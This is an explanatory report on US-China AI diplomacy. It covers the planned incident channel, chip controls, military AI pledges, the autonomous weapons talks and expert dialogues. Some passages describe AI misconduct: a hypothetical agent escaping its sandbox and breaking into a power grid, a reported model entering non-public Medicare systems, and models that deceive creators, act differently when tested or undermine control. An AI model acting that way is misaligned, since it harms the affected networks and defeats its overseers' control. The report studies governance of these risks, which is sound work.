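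The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not name any guardrails. The phrase is not in the Chinese readout or in the White House's September wording. In May the phrase was "standard guardrails", and The Next Web pointed out then that the governments had not agreed on the record what these would cover. Neither government has published a list. For now, "minimum guardrails" is best read as a journalist's label for something the two governments intend to do.

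It's also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a separate date, EconoTimes reported. The Korea Times had earlier interpreted the promised "next exchange" as the meeting of the two presidents. If that is right, the governments kept their promise with a short conversation at the summit. If they meant a working session between officials, there is no sign that it took place, although they could have held one without announcing it.

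### What an alert would have to do

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a model that can act on its own over the internet. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of an American power company. Engineers there see an intrusion from Chinese servers and report it as an attack. If the Chinese government can quickly tell the American government that the intrusion was an accident and explain how to stop the agent, the United States has less reason to retaliate.

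For this to work, the company has to notice the escape and report it to its government. An official then has to decide that the incident is serious enough to reveal to a rival. Somebody in Washington has to be available at any hour to receive the message and understand it, and the American government has to believe it. The two governments have published almost nothing about any of these steps.

The two governments have not said which incidents they would notify each other about. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, but in November Bessent spoke more broadly of "serious incidents" involving either country's models. Berkowitz (2026) noted in September that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

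A case from June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The incident involved an American model and a foreign government's computers, so it might well count as serious. But it did not threaten Chinese or American national security, and Australia is not part of the channel. Under the New York proposal, the United States would probably have had nothing to report to China, although Chinese officials might reasonably want to know that such a model can get into a government system.

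It isn't public who will staff the channel either. Bessent and He could pass messages to each other, but a finance official would need someone on hand who could tell a malfunctioning agent from a planned intrusion. A military link would be faster in a crisis, but soldiers may be quicker to suspect an attack.

The governments have also not said what the recipient of an alert must do. It could have to confirm receipt, warn its own companies, keep the details secret or hold off retaliation while it investigates. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could then misread a technical accident as an attack. A channel without such rules might still help, because leaders can improvise with a working phone line. But the Cold War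 precedents that people cite for it have a mixed record, and the sender of an AI alert may not understand what its model has done.

Each side also has reasons not to report an incident. A Chinese official who reports an escaped model gives Washington an argument for tighter chip controls, and perhaps a technical description of the model's weaknesses. An American official who reports one reveals what the best American models can do. Rules on how the recipient may use an alert would reduce both fears, and seem at least as important as defining an incident.

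### Chips, copied models and export controls

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the best ones come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The American government limits what these companies may sell to China. By the May summit, it had cleared ten Chinese buyers for the H200, a powerful but not top-tier Nvidia chip. The Next Web reported that sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold in the United States and that each shipment needed verification.

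On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had let these companies use chips they could not legally import. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply, and he thought they were "probably many years behind" in doing so.

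In the same interview, he said the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The claim is reasonable for that narrow promise, because neither side loses its lead by keeping a person in the decision, but it is harder to believe for the dialogue as a whole. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the détente, and China's complaint in Geneva had been about this kind of restriction.

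A second dispute is over distillation, in which a developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object to rivals distilling theirs. They accuse Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using their models' output to develop products far more cheaply and with fewer safeguards, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In April 2026 the White House announced measures against what it called "adversarial distillation", and it has accused Chinese entities of stealing technology on an "industrial scale".

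The accusation makes safety talks more difficult. To compare testing methods properly, experts have to discuss how models fail and what makes them refuse a dangerous request, and American companies may see that as teaching the people who copied them. But if distilled models do have weaker safeguards, the United States has an extra reason to want Chinese developers to test them well. Carnegie's proposal would suit this situation, since experts can discuss how to design a test without handing over a model or its answers.

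China is planning export controls too. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their list of controlled exports. They say they want to address the risk of AI escaping control or spreading improperly while still allowing normal exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Chinese diplomats will find it harder to argue that export controls on AI are simply a way to hold other countries back now that their own government justifies them as a safety measure. The proposal might help the dialogue, because officials on both sides now have to decide which AI technologies are too dangerous to export.

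Trump's opposition to international rules limits how far the talks can go. At the Shenzhen summit he said regulation could hamper innovation. Stan reported that Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written after the Washington agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments could still agree on guardrails between themselves, and Trump may mean no more than that. But Beijing wants to help set standards as Washington's equal, according to Lim (2026) in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Chinese negotiators may therefore see a bilateral dialogue as a first step towards wider rules, which Kratsios wants to prevent.

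### Obstacles from China's political system and from rivalry

One way to separate the two is to ask which obstacles would remain if China had free elections and a free press. The commercial side of the chip dispute probably would. Japan was a democracy and an ally in 1987, when the United States put tariffs on its electronics in a semiconductor dispute. American companies would also object to a democratic competitor that trained on their models' answers. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and he might worry about a commercial rival with any political system.

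But Washington did not try to stop Japan from buying advanced chips, and it now tries to stop China largely because of the Chinese military. In this case, it is hard to separate the role of China's political system from that of the rivalry. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and China's foreign ministry sharply rebuked it. On that view, Americans fear a Chinese lead partly because nobody inside China could restrain how its leaders used it. A Chinese lead would then be less alarming if China were an open society, though American officials would still not welcome it.

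Chinese commentators blamed the rivalry. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said that Washington's anxiety about China was distorting its priorities. Experts in that newspaper are unlikely to blame their own government, but Trump's words support part of their complaint. When a reporter asked him that month whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

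China's political system creates a more distinct obstacle to agreeing on what counts as a danger. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that listed a threat to the security of China's political regime among six principal risks of AI, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, similarly argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart. If China asked for the incident channel to cover such cases, an alert could concern an American chatbot that helped Chinese citizens organise a protest, and no American government could easily agree to act on that. The two sides can avoid the problem by limiting the channel to accidents such as escaped agents and attacks on computer networks, but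 they have to put that limit in writing.

They do seem to share some of the fear of losing control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that some may read this as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and notes that the journal did not call for slowing down. Xi's sentence about human control is vaguer, but he has now repeated it to Trump at two meetings.

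Secrecy is the other obstacle that comes mainly from the political system, and it affects the two sides unequally. China learns much of what it would want to know about accidents with American models from newspapers, lawsuits and the companies' own reports. The Medicare case, for example, is public, so Chinese officials needed no alert to learn about it. The United States can't count on Chinese journalists to expose a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory, so it has more to gain from honest alerts. China may expect something in return for them, such as easier access to chips. A Chinese company or local official may also hesitate to report bad news to Beijing, leaving the central government with nothing to send.

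The American government has also caused delays. The change of president helped end the first set of talks, and in 2026 one department tightened the chip rules while another negotiated the dialogue. These problems come partly from features of an open society, such as elections and public disagreement within a government. Chinese negotiators have reason to wonder whether an arrangement with Trump will outlast his presidency, just as Americans wonder whether China will report honestly.

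The channel still has no published definition and no named contact on either side. Neither rivalry nor China's political system explains these gaps, because the governments could fill them without addressing chip controls or censorship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time.

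## Military AI pledges that China and Russia joined or refused

The UN Dialogue, the Shanghai organisation and both General Assembly resolutions of 2024 leave out military AI. Governments instead deal with it at summits on responsible military AI, in treaty talks on autonomous weapons, in yearly UN votes and occasionally in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents.

Armed forces use AI in tasks besides weapons, such as sorting satellite images, planning supplies and suggesting targets to officers. Governments worry most that commanders will leave decisions about killing to software they can't predict, and that two armies' systems will react to each other faster than anyone can intervene.

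### The Hague, 2023: China and the United States both sign

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The participating governments agreed on a "call to action" and announced a Global Commission of experts to work out how armed forces could develop and use AI responsibly.

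More than 60 countries signed, including the United States and China, according to Sterling's 2023 Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives a lower count of 57, which includes every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The organisers had not invited Russia because it had invaded Ukraine the year before. They did invite China, so they were punishing Russia for its conduct rather than its political system. Israel attended but did not sign.

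The signatories promised to use military AI in line with their "international legal obligations" and without undermining security, stability or accountability. Most governments would say they already do this. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that states could build whatever they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

China's representative, Jian Tan, urged countries at the summit to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the UN. The United States presented its own framework, under which AI weapons should involve "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, asked the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law.

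### Seoul, 2024: China stays out

The second summit, on 9 and 10 September 2024, drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). 61 states supported its text, the Blueprint for Action. According to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "responsible" at this summit meant that armed forces should obey international law, hold people accountable, use reliable AI, keep an appropriate level of human involvement and make the AI's workings easier to explain.

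The states that endorsed the Blueprint also promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in GZERO Media, 2024).

Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that the United States endorsed the Blueprint and China did not. According to the website Coinlive, Ma Shengkun of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department told the summit that the major powers in particular should be prudent with military AI, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. His remarks don't conflict with the Blueprint, so they don't explain the refusal. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggests "strategic reasons" without specifying them. India and Israel also attended without signing, and the organisers again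 excluded Russia.

China signed the call to action but not the more specific Blueprint that followed nineteen months later. It acted similarly at the civilian AI summits, where it endorsed the general Bletchley Declaration but none of the texts on testing or thresholds. Still, little in the ministry's summary of the Blueprint seems likely to have required China to give up much.

### A Coruña, 2026: neither power signs

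Spain hosted the third summit in the city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The outcome, *Pathways to Action*, which REAIM (2026) published in full, is the most practical of the three texts. It invites governments to:

- review the legality of AI-enabled weapons and assess their risks before using them;
- train the people who operate these systems, and their commanders, in what the systems can't do;
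- keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents;
- appoint an official to coordinate responsible military AI.

Governments should also build confidence in one another, for example by sharing how they review weapons, exploring visits to each other's facilities and "considering crisis-communication arrangements". Almost all of these measures are voluntary, and several apply only where "consistent with national security". The endorsing states agreed that when AI gives advice on targeting and similar matters, it should "support, not replace" human judgement. The text no longer includes the nuclear promise made in Seoul.

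Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed the joint declaration on the day (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). A later list has 45 names (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

| Summit | Text | Attendance | Endorsers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 2,000 people | 57, or "more than 60" | Yes | Yes |
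| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 1,952 people from 96 countries | 61 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 countries | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have given an official reason. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said strained relations between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so.

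The American withdrawal probably mattered more than the text's greater detail. The Seoul Blueprint was also more specific than its predecessor, and included nuclear weapons, yet it had about as many endorsers. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. It also mentions quarrels between Washington and Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

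The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's new resolutions on military AI. For this reason, RSIS rejects some observers' view that the resolutions had drawn support away from REAIM.

### How one state can block a treaty on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. Critics call them killer robots. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as landmines and bans blinding lasers.

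The parties decide everything by consensus and, unlike the General Assembly, don't vote when they can't reach it. A single government can therefore block a proposal by continuing to object.

China has taken a subtler position than outright refusal. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

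1. It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be banned. The ban would then cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, because commanders don't want a weapon that attacks its own side and can't be switched off. It would not cover a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but obeys an order to return, although such a drone is much closer to what people fear and what companies are building. China can therefore support a prohibition in principle without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

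### The November 2026 review conference

The talks had made some progress before the conference. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus the final report on its three years of work, its chair told a UN meeting (United Nations, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 countries had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Russia, China and the United States are all parties to the convention, so none of them had blocked the consensus.

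The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to launch negotiations on a binding treaty, to be finished within a year. On the first day Russia started a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute used up time and concerned the outsiders who would report what governments said in the room. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that on Friday Russia was still holding up agreement.

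The delegates agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, and they have until 2028 to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. Russia thus kept the consensus rule for the next round and left open whether the outcome will bind anyone.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Campaigners were angrier. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

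Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Israel, like Russia, opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report does not list China among the opponents. Under the consensus rule, however, a government that privately dislikes a treaty can stay quiet while another objects. It is unknown how the United States, Israel or China would have acted if Russia had given way.

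States that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They got much firmer rules that way, but Russia, China and the United States never joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would leave out several of the countries with the most advanced programmes.

### How states voted at the UN

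Recorded votes in the General Assembly show more fully where governments stand. Each autumn the Assembly's disarmament committee votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later. These resolutions only express concern and call for more work towards rules.

In the first committee vote, in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the UN record cited by Computer Weekly. China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those that abstained.

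In December 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 in favour, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2024) named the eighteen states that voted against or abstained. The table sorts them by their usual Freedom House rating.

| December 2024 | Not Free | Free or Partly Free |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | None |
| Abstained | China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye | Estonia, Fiji, India, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine |

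All three states that voted against the resolution have closed political systems, but most of those that abstained do not. Most closed states must have supported it, because Freedom House rates more than 50 countries Not Free and only 27 of the UN's 193 members, including those that were absent, did not vote in favour. The United States also supported it.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the next resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The committee vote had been 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The United States, the largest military power, had supported both earlier resolutions but this time joined Russia in voting against. In 2026 the number in favour was 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support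 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2026), so support has hardly changed since 2024 despite the US reversal.

A separate 2025 resolution dealt with the risks of AI related to nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. These states include democracies such as Britain and France as well as China, Russia and North Korea.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024

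Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. China's readout included the same point. The two presidents also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement is narrower than the similar promise that China had just avoided in Seoul. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covered the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. Under the Lima statement, a president who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles still controls the decision, though the danger may lie mostly in that false report.

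The setting may also have influenced China's decisions. In Lima, China exchanged the same promise with the United States, its main rival, whereas in Seoul it would have signed a text prepared by American allies. Jian Tan's complaint in The Hague about "hegemony" makes this explanation plausible, though no Chinese official has given it as the reason.

The Lima statement is political and sets no procedure. Neither government has to show the other how its nuclear command works, and neither is likely to.

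### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Two years later, Bessent described a much broader understanding between Trump and Xi. The day after their meeting in Shenzhen, he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported.

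A pledge to involve people in any military decision is broader than one that covers only major military actions. Suppose a drone loses radio contact with its operator, then picks out a supply truck and destroys it. The strike would violate the broader pledge. Under the narrower one, a single truck probably wouldn't count, and a thousand drones that each destroy one truck might not either, in which case the pledge would leave autonomous weapons largely unaffected.

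The broad version would also cover systems that militaries have used for decades, such as warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to have agreed to give these up, so the presidents more likely meant the narrower version.

"Involved" is a weak word in either version, because a general who approves an operation is involved in it even if software then chooses every target. The Lima statement used "control", which is a stricter requirement.

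China's readout does not confirm Bessent's account, because its general line about human control doesn't mention armed forces, weapons or military decisions. The readout is compatible with what Bessent said, and Xi may well have agreed to it. But the Americans can quote only their own finance minister, whereas both governments published the nuclear promise in 2024 and could hold each other to the text. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out more than a week after the summit.

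### Does openness or military power predict who signs?

The table compares six states across two REAIM summits and the 2024 vote.

| State | Freedom House status | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | UN vote, December 2024 | A Coruña text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not Free | No | Abstained | No |
| Russia | Not Free | No invitation | Against | No |
| India | Partly Free | No | Abstained | No |
| Israel | Free | No | Abstained | No |
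| United States | Free | Yes | In favour | No |
| United Kingdom | Free | Yes | In favour | Yes |

A state's openness partly predicts whether it joins REAIM pledges. Most of the 45 governments on the Spanish list are European democracies or their partners, and Türkiye is the only one that Freedom House has rated Not Free for years. But the list also reflects which governments have close ties with the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts. At the UN, where every state can vote, most closed states supported the 2024 resolution. Israel's record is the same as China's, except that China signed the 2023 call to action and Israel did not.

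Military power explains states' positions somewhat better. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. But Britain and France signed in A Coruña despite having nuclear weapons and large arms industries. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are also exceptions, since they have small armed forces but abstained in 2024 and are missing from the Spanish list.

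The Baltic states' record suggests a better explanation, which is that a government's position depends on whether it expects to need the weapon soon. Poland has the same record, and all four countries fear a Russian attack, which is why they have also left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Ukraine, which is already fighting Russia with drones, abstained on the 2024 resolution too. A small democracy next to a hostile power can have as much reason as a large autocracy to avoid limits on its weapons. This explanation doesn't fit every case either, since Finland, Norway and Ukraine all border Russia but signed in A Coruña, perhaps because the text required so little of them.

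States' support for a text also depends on what it would forbid. Nuclear-armed democracies and dictatorships all withheld support from the 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons and AI, although several of the democracies readily sign general pledges on responsible use.

None of this explains why the same state changes its position. China signed in 2023 and declined in 2024 under the same leader and political system. It may have declined because the text was more detailed or because its relationship with the hosts' main ally had worsened, but the public evidence doesn't show which. The United States supported the Blueprint in 2024 and rejected its successor in 2026 with much the same armed forces, and the obvious cause is its change of administration.

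Excluding Russia from the first two REAIM summits made it easier to agree on a text at each, but neither text applies to Russia's weapons. Russia is a member of the CCW, which gave it the power to weaken the mandate for everyone. Governments that want binding rules by 2028 face both problems, and must also overcome objections from the United States and Israel.

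## Chinese scientists in international expert dialogues

China's government endorsed none of the AI summits' detailed texts on testing and thresholds, but some of China's best-known scientists have signed stronger statements. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, called for an urgent international consensus on "red lines", meaning risks the world may find intolerable. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had proposed their own red lines at a meeting in Beijing.

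### How track two dialogue works

The hosts of a track two dialogue invite scientists, former officials and sometimes company managers, who attend as individuals. The participants talk privately for a few days, often draft a joint statement, and then take their ideas to their governments.

Expert dialogues suit governments that distrust each other. If a diplomat mentions a possible compromise, the other side may treat it as a concession and ask for more. A professor can mention the same compromise, and the government can later adopt it, ignore it or point out that the professor spoke only for himself.

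Each side also learns about the other through these dialogues. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were discussing official talks, but unofficial ones can do the same. Beijing presumably learns about the US too, which is one reason security officials may be wary of unofficial talks.

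A weakness of expert dialogues is that participants cannot make commitments on behalf of their governments. At a Brookings event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan said official talks are important because they show a "green light from the top in China". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment listed work that technical experts could do before their governments accept any limits. They could compare ways to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. They could also discuss how to build a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that a model cannot escape.

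### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-documented of these meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first one just before the Bletchley Park summit: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

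The table counts the signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. It classes signatories as Chinese if they work at institutions in mainland China.

| Meeting | Signatories | Chinese signatories | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
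| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Mandatory evaluations, verifiable red lines, safer design |

In Beijing, the scientists proposed a ban on developing AI systems that can:

1. copy or improve themselves autonomously;
2. seek power;
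3. deceive their creators;
4. enable people to build weapons of mass destruction;
5. conduct cyberattacks.

These red lines are more useful than the Bletchley Declaration's general warning because each describes something a tester could look for. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but their signatures did not bind their companies. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reported. That would not necessarily cross the first red line, since people could still approve each step, but it is the kind of development that worried the scientists.

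On the second day, the group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of FAR.AI, whose founder signed the statement. But officials risk very little by expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting.

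*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the enforcement proposals from the Venice meeting. The participants wanted developers of frontier AI to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body would coordinate the response to emergencies and could later check how each country applied the rules. Countries could make market access depend on compliance. The full statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also calls on experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting. The participants also proposed funding research into verification, so that states could trust each other's safety claims.

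Eleven people from Chinese institutions signed this statement, including Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government. The statement goes well beyond anything the Chinese government has endorsed at a summit.

The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and for developers to design systems that are safe from the start. Two signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, which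 brought the group a little closer to the government.

The scientists again met senior officials. In the same city, the day after the meeting ended, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, but the functions in its founding agreement do not include checking anyone's models.

The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. No public statement from one seems to exist.

### Talks on security, research and evidence

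Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has held long-running talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, according to the Carnegie paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Brookings is the main American partner. In an April 2024 Brookings article, former American officials Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote about laying the groundwork for an official dialogue. The American and Chinese governments first met on AI about six weeks later, in Geneva.

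That timing suggests the unofficial talks may have helped prepare the official talks, although Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold them the previous November. The two leaders' later promise in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also falls within the subject of the unofficial talks. But there is no public evidence that the experts proposed it, and two nuclear powers could easily have thought of it themselves.

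At a 2025 conference in Singapore, scientists from several regions agreed on which AI safety problems most need research. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, follows a "defence-in-depth" model, which uses several layers of protection in case one fails. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tse and several other Chinese experts contributed to it.

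A second meeting followed in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Huawei, as well as from Japan's government safety institute. Huawei's staff seem unlikely to join a session for like-minded countries at an AI summit, since Britain has ordered the company's equipment out of its 5G networks, but agreeing on a list of research problems doesn't require anyone to make concessions.

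However, even research can be sensitive. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry about accidentally improving China's dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. A better method for controlling a model might also make the model more useful to an army.

The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, deals with evidence and leaves policy to governments. Zeng sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write that edition and the second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but that the experts had full discretion over the content.

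The newsletter article *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) reported that China backed the report's 2026 edition and the United States declined to. Backing a summary of the science is a modest step, but it makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the risks the report describes.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

By early 2025, ten jurisdictions had founded AI safety institutes, most of which are government bodies that study or test AI. China introduced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about it and found that it works very differently from the British institute.

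| | British institute | CnAISDA, as of mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of the government | A network with an unclear relationship to the government |
| Staff | More than 100 | No dedicated staff, as far as outsiders could tell |
| Budget | About £50 million a year | No separate budget, as far as outsiders could tell |
| Tests frontier models | Yes | No, but some of its members do |
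| Main task | Testing and research | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng were the main figures behind it. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes linked to the industry ministry. Some of these members test whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals and whether its answers might damage China's image. Both kinds of test fall under *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security".

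Singer and colleagues give several reasons why China chose a network. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been trying to become the national institute, and a network spared the leadership from choosing between them. It also gave China someone to send to meetings on frontier risks without creating an inspector who might slow down Chinese companies. Canada, France and India had also built networks out of existing bodies.

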